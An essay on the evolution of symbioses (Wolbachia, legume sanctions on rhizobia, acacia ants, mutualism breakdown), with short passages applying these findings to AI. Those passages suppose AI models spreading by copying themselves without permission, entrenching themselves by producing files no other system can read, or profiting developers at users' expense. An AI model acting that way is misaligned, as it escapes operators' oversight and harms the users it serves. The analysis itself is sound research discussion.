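The clearest example outside the laboratory of a shift towards benefit is a strain of *Wolbachia* that spread north through California in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* from the 1980s. In laboratory tests at the time, infected females laid fewer eggs than uninfected ones. But the strain also causes cytoplasmic incompatibility, which means that many of the embryos die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. Infected females can mate safely with any male, so the infection can spread by lowering the reproductive success of females that lack it.

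This advantage depends on infected males being common. If transmission is perfect, a harmful infection dies out unless its frequency exceeds a threshold, which equals the fraction of eggs that carriers lose to the infection divided by the fraction of embryos it kills in incompatible matings. If carriers lose 20% of their eggs and 45% of those embryos die, the threshold is 44%.

Weeks, Turelli and colleagues (2007), in *From Parasite to Mutualist*, repeated the egg counts with flies caught in 2004. In the earlier tests, infected females had laid 19% fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Now they laid 10% more. To find out which partner had changed, the team bred *Wolbachia* from 1988 into the newer flies and the newer *Wolbachia* into flies from 1988. The number of eggs depended on which bacteria the flies carried, with no detectable effect from the flies' own genes. The flies produce 10 to 15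 generations a year, so the reversal took fewer than 300 generations.

In the wild, the change was probably smaller. Among females caught in 1988 and 1989, infected ones laid 8% fewer eggs on average, and in 1992 and 1993 they laid 3% more, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Turelli and colleagues later questioned whether the strain had ever been harmful in nature. It spread about 100 kilometres a year, which is plausible only if people carried a few infected flies far ahead and those flies could start new local outbreaks. Under the persistence condition, an infection that rare can increase only if it gives its hosts a net benefit.

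Embryo killing did not change measurably over these years. Selection among compatible *Wolbachia* strains favours the strain whose carriers leave the most infected offspring, and killing the embryos of uninfected females does not affect which strain that is. But the killing does help *Wolbachia* persist in a species, and Turelli and colleagues argue that it can do so after any benefit to the host has faded.

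### Inherited symbionts that still do harm

A symbiont that passes only through mothers gains nothing from sons. *Should sex-ratio distorting parasites abandon horizontal transmission?* therefore states that such a symbiont spreads if an infected mother leaves more infected daughters than an uninfected mother leaves daughters. A parasite can meet this condition by turning sons into daughters. If it reaches 95% of offspring and makes all of those female, it can spread even while destroying nearly half of its host's reproduction, as long as infected mothers have at least 53% as many offspring as uninfected ones.

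A symbiont that distorts its host's sex ratio even slightly can persist while helping the host less. *Reciprocal Host–Wolbachia Interactions Shape Infection Persistence Upon Loss of Cytoplasmic Incompatibility* simulated *Wolbachia* that had lost the ability to kill embryos and found that the bacterium had to raise its host's egg production by about 5.13% to persist. A 3% distortion of the sex ratio cut the required increase to about 1.64%, and a 5% distortion eliminated it.

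Other *Wolbachia* strains kill male offspring. *The joint evolutionary histories of Wolbachia and mitochondria in Hypolimnas bolina* traced how one such strain spreads in that butterfly by comparing infections with mitochondrial DNA, which also passes from mothers to offspring. Of 92 butterflies with one mitochondrial type, 90 carried the strain. It did not appear across the other types living in the same places, as would be expected if it also moved between unrelated butterflies, so the strain persists by inheritance alone even though it kills males.

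Inherited parasites can also fail to become milder when they must damage the host to reach its offspring. García-Ordóñez and Pagán describe models in which this need reverses the usual prediction that inheritance favors lower virulence, and they cite raspberry ringspot virus, whose more virulent strains enter seeds more often. Other parasites are inherited at one stage of their life cycle and kill their host at another. The microsporidian *Edhazardia aedis* passes from a female mosquito to her eggs, and the larvae that hatch from them die young, releasing spores that infect other larvae.

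How much *Edhazardia* relies on each of its two routes depends on the host's condition. Zilio, Thiévent and Koella (2018), in *Host genotype and environment affect the trade-off between horizontal and vertical transmission*, exposed about 1,900 mosquito larvae to the parasite and gave some of them half the standard food. On full rations, 42% of the mosquitoes became females able to pass the parasite to their eggs, and 0.2% died early with spores that could infect other larvae. On half rations, the figures were 7% and 5%. Poorly fed larvae take longer to mature, which gives the parasite more time to make the spores that spread when the host dies. They also reproduce poorly as adults, so the parasite loses fewer chances to spread through eggs when they die early.

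### Helpful partners without inheritance

Many hosts acquire their helpful partners anew each generation. Legumes take up rhizobia from the soil, and plants acquire root fungi and some squid acquire bacteria in similar ways. Ledru, Garnier and colleagues (2022) note in *Mutualists construct the ecological conditions that trigger the transition from parasitism* that some hosts keep such partners helpful by giving less to those that help less. That ability probably took time to evolve, so the researchers asked how help could have begun without it.

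Their model places hosts on a grid, with at most one host per cell and one symbiont per host. Symbionts begin as parasites, and the offspring of both species scatter across the whole grid. Mutations can then change how much of its resources each partner devotes to helping the other and what share of its offspring settles nearby. When helpful hosts and symbionts both keep their offspring close, those offspring tend to become partners too, which has much the same effect as hosts inheriting their parents' symbionts. Clusters of these helpful pairs fill up with hosts, which intensifies competition for space. Hosts with parasitic symbionts produce fewer offspring and suffer most from the crowding. The mutualists thus create conditions in which they can spread, though the parasites, which still scatter widely, survive alongside them.

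Something similar may happen with *Ascogregarina taiwanensis*, which infects larvae of the Asian tiger mosquito through the water they live in and had been classed by biologists as a weak parasite. Girard, Laÿs and colleagues (2026), in *Mutualism in disguise*, found that 89% of larvae became infected if they grew up in the water where their infected mothers had laid eggs, compared with 12% if the researchers moved the eggs to sterile water. Transmission that looks horizontal is therefore largely from mother to offspring. Infected mothers laid about as many eggs as uninfected ones, and their larvae were 8.4% larger. The parasite still harms its host when food is short or infections are heavy, and the experiment does not show that transmission from mother to offspring caused the benefit to evolve.

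### Counterparts in AI

An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles an inherited symbiont. If the developer goes out of business, the model stops running, and if users leave, the developer has less reason to base its next model on this one. A trait of the model therefore lasts only if the developer does well enough to produce successors and those successors keep the trait. This dependence favours traits that benefit the developer, as inheritance favours symbionts that benefit their hosts. Transmission is far less reliable than through insect eggs, however, because a developer can train a trait away or start again with a new model while its business thrives. By the persistence condition, a trait that half of all successors lost would have to double the developer's rate of producing successors in order to persist.

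The host in this comparison is the developer, which can succeed at its users' expense. The butterfly's *Wolbachia* depends on daughters and kills sons. A model could meet the condition in a similar way if it made money for the developer that reproduces it by encouraging users to spend more than they could afford. A model's success is tied more closely to its users' interests when they run it themselves and would drop it if it stopped helping. Even then, it could stay in use by making life harder for people without it, for instance by producing files that no other system could read, much as some *Wolbachia* strains kill the embryos of uninfected females.

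A model whose weights anyone can download, or one that can copy itself onto new machines, has something like a horizontal route. As with a symbiont, the main consequence is that the model can outlast any particular host, in this case its operator. But a parasite generally has to take more from its present host to infect others sooner, whereas copying a file takes almost nothing from the operator who already has it. An AI could therefore spread widely without exploiting anyone, and the trade-off theory gives no reason to expect the fastest-spreading models to be the most harmful.

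It also matters who makes the copy. Operators choose which models to download, much as legumes take up bacteria from the soil, and models that spread this way can stay helpful if operators can tell which ones help. A model that copies itself without permission takes away that choice, so it is more like an infection.

A single model that behaved differently once it could copy itself would be following a conditional strategy, closer to the change in *Edhazardia* when its host is underfed. Where models vary and compete, how often they spread to new operators matters as much as whether they can. If 95% of a model's operators passed it on to their successors, it could last without benefiting any of them only if it gained at least one new operator per generation for every twenty it had.

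## How hosts reward help and punish cheating

Each legume picks up its rhizobia from the soil. When its nodules break down, some of the bacteria return to the soil and can infect the next legume that grows there, so their success depends only loosely on that of any one plant. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) points out that a plant also usually carries several strains at once, although each nodule normally holds the descendants of a single bacterium. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and rhizobia in a nodule fix far more than they need. A strain that fixed none could live on the plant's sugar while other strains kept the plant alive, and those strains would be helping their rival survive.

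Some strains fix little or no nitrogen and are common in certain soils, so biologists have had to explain why these strains have not replaced the helpful ones.

### Choice, sanctions and feedback

Sachs, Mueller and colleagues (2004), in *The evolution of cooperation*, start from Darwin's point that natural selection cannot favour a trait in one species solely for the benefit of another, so helping must also benefit the helper or its relatives. Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, described two ways this can happen, which they called partner fidelity and partner choice. In partner fidelity, the same individuals interact repeatedly, and one that fails to cooperate does worse in later rounds. In partner choice, two individuals may interact only once, but one of them can choose its partner, so poor helpers miss out on the benefits.

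Partner choice happens before the exchange begins. Many hosts can also sanction a partner afterwards, by imposing a loss on it if it helps too little. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020) separates the two by whether the nodule has formed. A plant exercises choice when it forms more nodules with one strain than with another, and it imposes a sanction when it sends less sugar to an unproductive nodule.

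Partner fidelity can reward a helper without the host singling it out. If bacteria supply nitrogen, the plant grows more leaves and makes more sugar, and some of that sugar reaches the bacteria. This feedback rewards a helper that stays with one host long enough. It works poorly when several strains share a plant that spreads its sugar evenly, because idle strains receive as much sugar as the strain that supplied the nitrogen.

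Whichever mechanism is at work, cheaters spread when the cost they save exceeds the penalty they can expect:

c > p × s

A cheater leaves 1 + c − ps descendants for every one that a helper leaves. Here c is the extra reproduction the cheater gets from the energy it saves, p is the chance that the host responds to it, and s is the reproduction it loses if the host does, with c and s measured as fractions of a helper's reproduction. If s is 50% and the host always responds, a cheater outreproduces a helper only if c is more than 50%. If the host responds to one cheater in five, c needs to be only just over 10%.

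### The soybean experiment

Soybeans cannot reliably keep out rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen, so partner choice alone does not protect them. In 2003, Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether the plants impose sanctions once the bacteria are inside their roots. They used a single, normally helpful strain so that differences between strains could not affect the results. To stop it from fixing nitrogen, they replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen with only about 0.03% nitrogen. They estimated that this cut fixation to about 1% of its normal rate.

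They did this at three scales. In the first experiment, the gas surrounded the whole root system. In the second, they divided the roots of each of 12 plants between two chambers, one with ordinary air and one with argon. In the third, they enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant in separate small chambers for ten days. At every scale, nodules whose bacteria could not fix nitrogen ended up with fewer bacteria, about half as many overall. About half as many bacteria also escaped from these nodules into the surrounding sand or water, and those that did survived less well in sand over the next five months.

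When a whole plant lacks nitrogen, it grows poorly and has less to give any of its bacteria, so their numbers might fall for that reason alone. The second and third experiments are more informative because they put fixing and non-fixing nodules on the same plant, where a difference between them must have a local cause. In both experiments the fixing nodules grew heavier, and in the divided plants the roots on the fixing side did too.

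The plants seem to have restricted the bacteria's oxygen. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules let less oxygen through and contained less of it. If the plants had mainly cut off sugar, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen inside the nodules would have risen. The bacteria were also unlikely to have lacked nitrogen for their own growth, since Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days.

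It is less clear how this compares with the inequality. *Reply to Kiers et al* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2011) points out that cheaters must lose enough to be deterred, so showing that they lose something is not sufficient. The argon treatment probably measured only the loss. Without nitrogen, the enzyme that fixes it keeps using energy and gives off hydrogen, so these bacteria may have saved little by not helping. A natural cheater that shut the enzyme down would save that energy, and other experiments are needed to measure how much it gains.

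Work on other legumes suggests that hosts can also punish cheating in ways that don't involve oxygen. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating in this relative of alfalfa with argon and with mutant bacteria that lacked a working enzyme. The plant repressed the functions that support the partnership and switched on defences like those it uses against disease.

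### Punishment or self-interest

Weyl and colleagues agreed with Kiers that legumes cut support to poor nodules, but disagreed about what to call it. They reserved the word "sanction" for a host that works out how its partner has behaved and punishes it, which can require committing to a response the host would rather not carry out. They argued that a plant only does what is best for its own future growth, dropping an unproductive nodule much as it drops a damaged branch, and that the effect on the bacteria is incidental. Kiers and colleagues also described the plant's response as an efficient way of distributing resources, with the harm to cheaters as a side effect, so the two sides differed less about the biology than the exchange might suggest.

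On the self-interested account, a plant that can get nitrogen from the soil with less energy should shut down its nodules even while the bacteria in them are still fixing nitrogen. This response favours helpful partners only while the host needs their help. Because the host gives up nothing extra by responding this way, the response is more dependable than a punishment that hurts both sides. In people's dealings with AI, dropping a product that is no longer worth its price is like the plant's response, while shutting down a system that still does most of an organisation's work would be a punishment that hurts both sides.

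### How cheaters escape

A plant that controls oxygen nodule by nodule has trouble punishing a cheating strain that shares a nodule with a helpful one. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that DNA fingerprinting showed nodules with more than one strain were common in wild-growing annual lupines. It also reports that soybean nodules received only partial sanctions when they fixed nitrogen at intermediate rates, as mixed nodules would.

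Suppose half the bacteria in a nodule fix nitrogen, half do not, and the plant responds by cutting its support by a quarter. If the cut affects both strains equally, the cheater still outgrows the helper beside it whenever fixing nitrogen reduces a strain's own growth (c > 0). But the cheater does worse than helpers in nodules of their own. Whether it spreads depends on how often strains share a nodule and how severely the plant punishes nodules whose output it can assess.

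*Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) describes legumes punishing less helpful rhizobia by making the specific plant cells that house them age and die early. It also found that sanctioning in mixed nodules trades off with defence against the plant's enemies, so a plant under attack may not be able to do both well.

Yucca plants face the same difficulty. Yucca moths pollinate the flowers and lay eggs in them, and the plant drops flowers that carry too many eggs. Several moths may use one flower, so the plant cannot drop one moth's eggs and keep another's. Weyl and colleagues argue that dropping flowers can still punish cheaters if a single cheating moth does enough damage to get its flower dropped, since moths that lay few eggs then escape by using flowers that cheaters have not visited. A cheater that did only a little harm and always shared flowers with other moths would be much harder to remove.

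Bacteria can also interfere with the host's response. *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia* (Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2019) describes a strain of soybean rhizobia that makes rhizobitoxine, a chemical that blocks the plant's ability to limit the number of nodules. The strain forms many nodules and fixes little nitrogen. In another species of rhizobia, a single gene reduces nitrogen fixation and leads to five to ten times as many nodules. In what looks like an arms race, some soybeans have since evolved resistance that shuts out strains making rhizobitoxine, and some hosts of the second species block the effects of its gene.

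Plant breeders may have unintentionally weakened crops' ability to punish idle bacteria. In a fertilised field, a plant loses little by feeding these bacteria, so a variety with lax sanctions can yield as much as a strict one, and breeders have no reason to reject it. There is little direct evidence for this, and *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (2022) still treats it as an open question whether some varieties sanction more strictly than others. The review suggests testing this by slowly lowering the nitrogen around a nodule until the plant starts to cut off the nodule's oxygen supply.

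Outside farms, extra nitrogen has had no consistent effect on how much rhizobia help plants. Gano-Cohen and colleagues compared rhizobia from wild plants at six Californian sites where soil nitrogen varied about tenfold. Rhizobia from the sites with more nitrogen were no less helpful, and in one of two comparisons they were slightly more helpful. An earlier 22-year fertiliser trial did produce less helpful rhizobia, but it added about ten times as much nitrogen as settles from the air at the most polluted Californian site. That decline may not have come from a change in the plants' sanctions, since fertiliser also changes which plants grow there.

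### The dispute over how common cheaters are

Some biologists think the problem has been exaggerated. The ecologist Megan Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, has argued that mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown and that many supposed cheaters gain nothing by cheating. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A strain that returns less than others is a cheater in the broad sense, but selection favours it only if it also reproduces more. A strain that fixes little nitrogen because a mutation broke one of its genes, or because it is adapted to another host, may gain no reproductive advantage from it.

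Frederickson also worked with Rebecca Batstone on an experiment that gives this view some of its best support. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes how the team planted barrel medick, a small legume, in soil containing two strains of rhizobia, one of which fixed nitrogen more effectively. They used five inbred plant lines that differed in how strongly they favoured better bacteria. After each plant fruited, they returned its roots to the pot so the nodules would release their bacteria, then sowed a new seed of the same line. Five plant generations took about a year.

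The more effective strain spread quickly in the soil with all five lines, and on some it had replaced the other within three generations. With four of the lines, both the bacteria and the plants came to gain more from the partnership than they had at the start. In the genetic data, bacterial variants associated with more nodules also tended to go with larger plants, and only one variant helped the bacteria but harmed the plant. That variant was already present at the start, so no new mutation of this kind became noticeable during the experiment.

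Since the plants could not evolve, the change must have come from selection on the bacteria. The evidence that sanctions caused it is weaker. The less choosy plants improved their bacteria too, and as The Molecular Ecologist notes, the data cannot show whether the plants treated individual nodules differently. Because the experiment began with only two strains, the winning strain might also have had some advantage unrelated to nitrogen, although that would less easily explain the new mutations.

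Researchers studying natural populations have reported the opposite pattern. *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Porter and Simms, 2014) found that selection consistently favoured cheating by rhizobia but did not favour plants that gave less to their bacteria. According to Gano-Cohen and colleagues, this result came from tests on 18 host lineages, in which the least helpful strains formed the largest nodules.

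Gano-Cohen's team tested 30 strains from the six Californian sites, each on its own in nitrogen-free sand, and 26 of them formed nodules. On local plants, the average strain made its host grow to 7.5 times the size of a plant without bacteria. Strain 156 made its host grow to only about three times the size of one without bacteria, yet it produced nearly twice the average weight of nodules and was more common than average where it came from. It therefore met the strict definition of a cheater, but it was still a mutualist by the no-interaction baseline, since a plant in that sand did far better with it than without any bacteria.

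Across all the strains, those that helped less tended to be more common in their local population. The relationship was weak, with helpfulness accounting for 16 to 18% of the variation in how common a strain was, but the team took it as evidence that selection favours cheating. Frederickson (2020) reanalysed the data in *No selection for cheating in a natural meta‐population of rhizobia* and concluded that the relationship was an artefact of unequal sampling. A strain's measured frequency depends on how many bacteria the researchers collected at its site. A strain found once has a frequency of 10% if they collected ten samples and 1% if they collected a hundred. If the less helpful strains happen to come from sites with fewer samples, they will look more successful even if cheating gives them no advantage.

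In their next paper, *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation* (2020), the Californian team of Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues tested 85 strains from ten sites. They found that 73 strains helped the plant by fixing nitrogen and six formed nodules without helping. The other six formed no nodules, except for one strain that formed a single nodule. From the strains' family tree, the team inferred at least three separate losses of the ability to help this host and five losses of the ability to form nodules on it. Losing the ability to help is a step towards exploitation, while losing the ability to form nodules looks more like abandoning the host.

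All the unhelpful strains sat at the tips of the tree, with no sign of an old lineage of cheaters that had diversified and lasted. This time, strains that helped more had larger nodules, which suggests that these strains reproduced better inside the plant. The paper leaves open how often unhelpful strains are fitter than helpful ones. It starts by assuming that mutation keeps producing unhelpful strains and selection keeps removing them.

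Tests that give each plant a single strain probably understate the conflict. A cheater alone on a plant has no helpful strains to exploit, and a starving host gives it little. A survey of many such tests found that strains which helped more usually had more nodule tissue, but Gano-Cohen and colleagues point out that most of its data came from plants and bacteria with no shared history. On present evidence, unhelpful partners appear often and some benefit from not helping, but they seldom take over. Effective enforcement would prevent a takeover, so the lack of one gives little reassurance about partnerships where enforcement is weak.

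### What a host needs to enforce help

A host must first detect poor help and trace it to the partner responsible. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) note in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions must respond even to small differences if a slightly less helpful partner can gain by keeping a little more for itself. A host that reacted only when nitrogen fell below half the normal supply would favour strains that supplied just over half. Tracing the shortfall is a separate problem, as shown by mixed nodules, which contain more than one strain. People who reward all AI systems alike are in the position of a plant feeding a mixed nodule.

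The host also needs something it can withhold without ruining itself. A soybean can starve one nodule because it has many others. Weyl and colleagues call this property modularity, and it lets the plant respond precisely and with little harm to itself. A plant with a single nodule would have to choose between an idle partner and none. An organisation that relies on one AI system for everything faces a similar choice when the system's work gets worse, even if it clearly sees the decline.

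Finally, the partner must have something to lose. Let O be what a partner could achieve away from this host, again as a fraction of a helper's reproduction inside it. If the host can only withdraw its support, the largest loss it can impose is 1 − O, so cheating pays whenever

c > p × (1 − O)

With perfect detection and O at 0.2, a cheater has to gain more than 80% to end up better off, but with O at 0.9 it needs only more than 10%. This limit doesn't apply to a host that can kill its partner, which may be one reason plants use defences as well as withdrawing resources. Batstone's bacteria had few alternatives, because each pot held one plant at a time and the next plant was always from the same line. Rhizobia in open ground can infect other plants or live in the soil without a host. As O approaches one, the penalty disappears however good the host's detection is, and a partner that does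 better alone gains nothing by staying.

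## What happens when one partner stops needing the other

A host can also stop benefiting from a partnership, either because the problem its partner solved has gone away or because the host has found a more efficient solution. Continuing to support the partner then wastes resources. Two long field experiments, one on trees guarded by ants and one on clover, tracked what happened to partnerships after a partner's service lost its value.

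### Acacias without browsing animals

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar from glands near its leaves. The ants attack animals that browse on the tree. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer et al., 2008) examines what happens when the browsing stops. At a site in Kenya, fences had kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kg out of six four-hectare plots since 1995. In 2005, Palmer and colleagues compared trees in these plots with trees in six open plots.

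The fenced trees had fewer working nectar glands and fewer swollen thorns. They were 47 to 70 years old and had been fenced for ten years, so a new generation had not replaced the old one. The same trees had reduced both, as a conditional response to lighter browsing.

Four ant species compete for the trees, and each colony tries to keep its tree to itself. The most common, *Crematogaster mimosae*, normally holds about 52% of the trees. It defends them aggressively, nests only in swollen thorns and relies heavily on nectar. In the fenced plots, its share of the trees was more than 30% lower and its colonies were 47% smaller. The remaining colonies defended their trees half as strongly when disturbed. They also tended sap-sucking scale insects, which provide ants with sugar at the tree's expense, on 19.4% of branches, compared with 9.7% in the open plots.

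A rival, *Crematogaster sjostedti*, doubled its share of the trees and became the most common ant in the fenced plots. It hardly visits the nectar glands and nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the wood, so it lost little when the trees cut back. It defends the trees less well and helps the beetles. When the researchers removed it from some trees, beetle attacks over the next 18 months were 77% lower than on trees where it remained. In eight years of records on more than 1,750 trees, those occupied by *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than trees with other ants and died at twice the rate.

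The doubled death rate is a comparison between trees with different ants, so it does not mean that fencing doubled deaths. If *C. sjostedti* went from 16% of trees to 32%, and its trees always died twice as often as the rest, protecting trees from the animals that eat them would raise overall mortality by about 14%, which is still surprising.

One ant species, *Crematogaster nigriceps*, avoided the cut in rewards. It prunes the buds of its tree, and trees that housed it kept nearly all their nectar glands and swollen thorns inside the fences. Palmer and colleagues suggest that pruning affects the tree in the same way as browsing. A partner can therefore keep its rewards by imitating the damage it is rewarded for preventing.

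In the AI argument, the AI corresponds to the tree, which stops needing a service, and people correspond to *C. mimosae*. The ants lost their rewards because their service was worth less to the tree, and they did not have to become worse guards for this to happen. The tree's response also left it with a more harmful occupant, so a party that stops rewarding help it no longer needs can still end up worse off.

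### Clover with free nitrogen

Fertiliser makes rhizobia less valuable to plants by supplying the nitrogen they would otherwise get from the bacteria. In *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists*, Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015) isolated rhizobia from the Michigan plots that Bedwell's team later sampled, some of which had been fertilised for about two decades. Clover grown with strains from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass than clover grown with strains from the unfertilised ones, and contained less chlorophyll. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* adds that both kinds of plot contained the same families of rhizobia, so the difference came from how the bacteria had evolved.

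The loss was larger when Bedwell and colleagues used whole soil instead of isolated strains. Clover given soil from the fertilised plots grew 55% less, because the best partners had become both less common and less helpful.

Lau, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium presence*, measured how the change affected the soil. They planted 180 large pots with a mixture of clovers, grasses and other plants. Pots with rhizobia from fertilised plots ended up with about 10% less ammonium, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, than pots with rhizobia from unfertilised plots. Pots without rhizobia had 25% less ammonium than pots with rhizobia from unfertilised plots, but did not differ significantly from pots with rhizobia from fertilised plots.

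The tests on clover measured how much the bacteria help a plant that needs nitrogen. In a fertilised field, a decline in the bacteria's usefulness might hardly affect the plant unless the fertiliser stopped. Similarly, people who stopped checking the quality of a service because they had a substitute might notice its decline only if they lost the substitute.

The reason the bacteria changed is less clear. The acacia team counted the nectar glands and thorns, but nobody has shown that clover in the Michigan plots stopped rewarding good bacteria. Scarcer clover could also have weakened selection for them. Oono and colleagues describe models in which soil nitrogen has almost no effect on how much nitrogen the bacteria fix, if plants can sanction even moderately poor strains. They also cite a study in which farming practices had little effect on how helpful rhizobia were, although those practices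 changed the soil in several ways at once.

### How often a mutualist becomes a parasite

No helpful species evolved into a parasite in either experiment. The acacias acquired a different ant, and the clover's bacteria became less helpful, but there was no evidence that the clover would have grown better without them. Biologists have to look at much longer periods to find out how often mutualists become parasites.

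In 2006 the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed family trees of many groups of species to see how mutualisms had ended. They found that many lineages had returned to living on their own. Shifts from mutualism to parasitism, which theory had concentrated on, looked relatively rare.

If nine closely related bacteria help their hosts and a tenth harms them, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor was a mutualist and one lineage became parasitic. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011) applied this reasoning to 350 species from across the bacteria and inferred 72 changes of lifestyle. Only two of these changes began with a mutualist, which became parasitic in one case and free-living in the other.

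They also examined 14 well-studied partnerships in more detail, including those of rhizobia with legumes and glowing bacteria with squid. Four showed signs of breakdown, and in all four, bacteria that already spent much of their lives outside a host had abandoned their hosts. Among the squid bacteria, this had happened at least three times.

Two years later, Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists*, built a denser tree of 405 species, nearly all from one large group of bacteria, the Proteobacteria. In their preferred reconstruction, mutualism evolved 38 times, 25 times from parasites and 13 times from free-living bacteria. Mutualists became parasitic twice and free-living three times.

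Drew and colleagues conclude, partly from this work, that mutualists rarely become parasites and more often return to free living. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second, because Sachs and his colleagues reconstructed the ancestors in several ways and got different answers about which kind of breakdown is more common.

| Method of reconstruction | Mutualist to parasite | Mutualist to free-living |
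|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Consensus of the two above | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Fewest possible changes | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The figures are averages over many versions of the tree or the reconstruction, so they may not be whole numbers. By every method, mutualism began far more often than it ended. But by two of the four methods, it ended in parasitism more often than in abandonment. The better evidence that abandonment is more common comes from the detailed partnerships, where all four breakdowns were abandonments.

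Counting changes can also mislead. The researchers classed 148 of the species in the tree as parasites and only 62 as mutualists, so parasites had more opportunities to change. To judge what a mutualist is likely to do next, we need the rate of change per lineage. Sachs and colleagues found that a model with separate rates for changes from parasite to mutualist and the reverse did not fit the data significantly better than a model with equal rates. This does not show that the rates are equal, since so few mutualists changed, but it makes the count of 25 against two less reassuring.

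In the preferred reconstruction, the two species groups that became parasites were *Pseudomonas syringae* and *Agrobacterium*, which both cause plant diseases. Other bacteria had probably passed them genes for attacking plants. If so, these partnerships ended because one partner gained a new ability, not because it gradually contributed less.

In the same model, the estimated extinction rate of mutualist lineages is higher than the rate at which they split into new ones. Extinction might therefore be a more common end for a mutualist than parasitism or free living. Estimates of this kind are uncertain because extinct lineages are missing from a tree of living species, so researchers have to infer them from the tree's shape.

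### When plants leave their fungi

Hosts can also leave a mutualism. Most land plants trade sugar for phosphorus and other nutrients with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow in and around their roots. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) compiled records for 3,736 species of seed plants and placed the species on a family tree. The ancestor of all seed plants almost certainly had these fungi, and most lineages have kept them for more than 350 million years. The team estimated that plants have completely lost the partnership about 25 times.

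Plants that lost their original fungi for good had another way to get nutrients. Some had switched to different fungi or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others had evolved ways of feeding that need no partner, such as catching insects or growing dense clusters of fine roots. Some lineages have neither the original fungi nor an alternative, but they all arose within the last 30 million years, and in the study's model they usually regain the fungi or acquire an alternative. Overall, plants regained the fungi at about ten times the rate they lost them.

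Some plant lineages acquired a new partner while they still had their fungi, and the old partnership then faded. Others lost the fungi first and acquired a substitute later. So a partnership can break down before either side is ready to live without it, although the plants that survived in the long run all found a replacement.

Root fungi are hard to identify, so the team checked what would happen if a quarter of the records were wrong in each direction, and the main results hardly changed. More seriously, the analysis counts only losses that the plant lineage survived. It also tracks only the plants, so it can't show what happened to the fungi they abandoned.

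Some plants that left this partnership are parasites. Werner and colleagues count them among the plants with an alternative to it, including some that steal from mycorrhizal fungi. A lineage can therefore be recorded as having abandoned a mutualism when it has started exploiting another organism.

### What family trees can miss

The family trees have other gaps. The 2011 tree included only bacteria whose DNA researchers had sequenced, a small and probably unrepresentative sample. It also gave each species a single label, although a symbiont's effect can depend on conditions or change within decades, as in California's *Wolbachia*. A species labelled as a mutualist may include strains that cheat. If selection favours cheating in California's rhizobia, as Gano-Cohen's team argued, a tree with one label per species would not show it.

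The most serious gap is that parasitic lineages may not last. Sachs and colleagues give two explanations for the lack of mutualists that became parasites: mutualism may be robust, or the new parasites may soon die out or change again. If the second explanation is right, the shifts could be common and still leave few traces. Suppose mutualists in some group became parasitic 50 times in 100 million years and each parasitic lineage lasted a million years. On average, only half a lineage would be alive at any moment, so a biologist looking at living species would probably find one or none.

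*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a recent paper, simulates plants and fungi that evolve how much of their resources they trade. Many simulated partnerships went through a period of parasitism before settling into stable mutualism, and some went through one before going extinct. In 8% of the conditions tested, the relationship kept moving back and forth between mutualism and parasitism. We can't infer from the simulations how common such periods are in nature, but one too short to show up in an evolutionary tree could still last for thousands of host generations.

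### How one partner comes to depend on the other

Partners usually become more dependent by losing abilities that the partnership has made unnecessary. When a bacterium receives an amino acid from its host, mutations that break the genes for making that amino acid no longer reduce the bacterium's reproduction, so selection stops removing those mutations.

An unused gene disappears slowly if keeping it does not hinder reproduction. With a one-in-a-million chance per generation that a mutation breaks the gene, half the population would still have a working copy after about 700,000 generations. The gene disappears much faster if losing it saves resources. If bacteria without it reproduce 1% faster, they can go from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. Selection does not preserve the gene as insurance, because losing it helps the bacteria immediately and harms them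 only if the partner leaves.

Most species of *Amanita*, the group of mushrooms that includes the fly agaric, live on sugar from tree roots, but their ancestors fed on dead plants. *The Irreversible Loss of a Decomposition Pathway Marks the Single Origin* links this change to the loss of genes for digesting cellulose, the main material of plant cell walls. Without these genes, the fungi cannot go back to feeding on dead plants.

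Inheritance makes the losses worse. Only some of a host's bacteria reach each of its offspring, and in such small populations even harmful mutations can spread by chance. Bacteria sealed inside a host also rarely meet others that could supply working copies of lost genes. Sachs and colleagues call the move to strict inheritance "symbiont capture" and describe it as often irreversible. They found no breakdowns among the captured symbionts in the 14 partnerships they studied. *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence* (Chomicki, Kiers and Renner, 2020) likewise found support for the prediction that less dependent partners return to independence more often.

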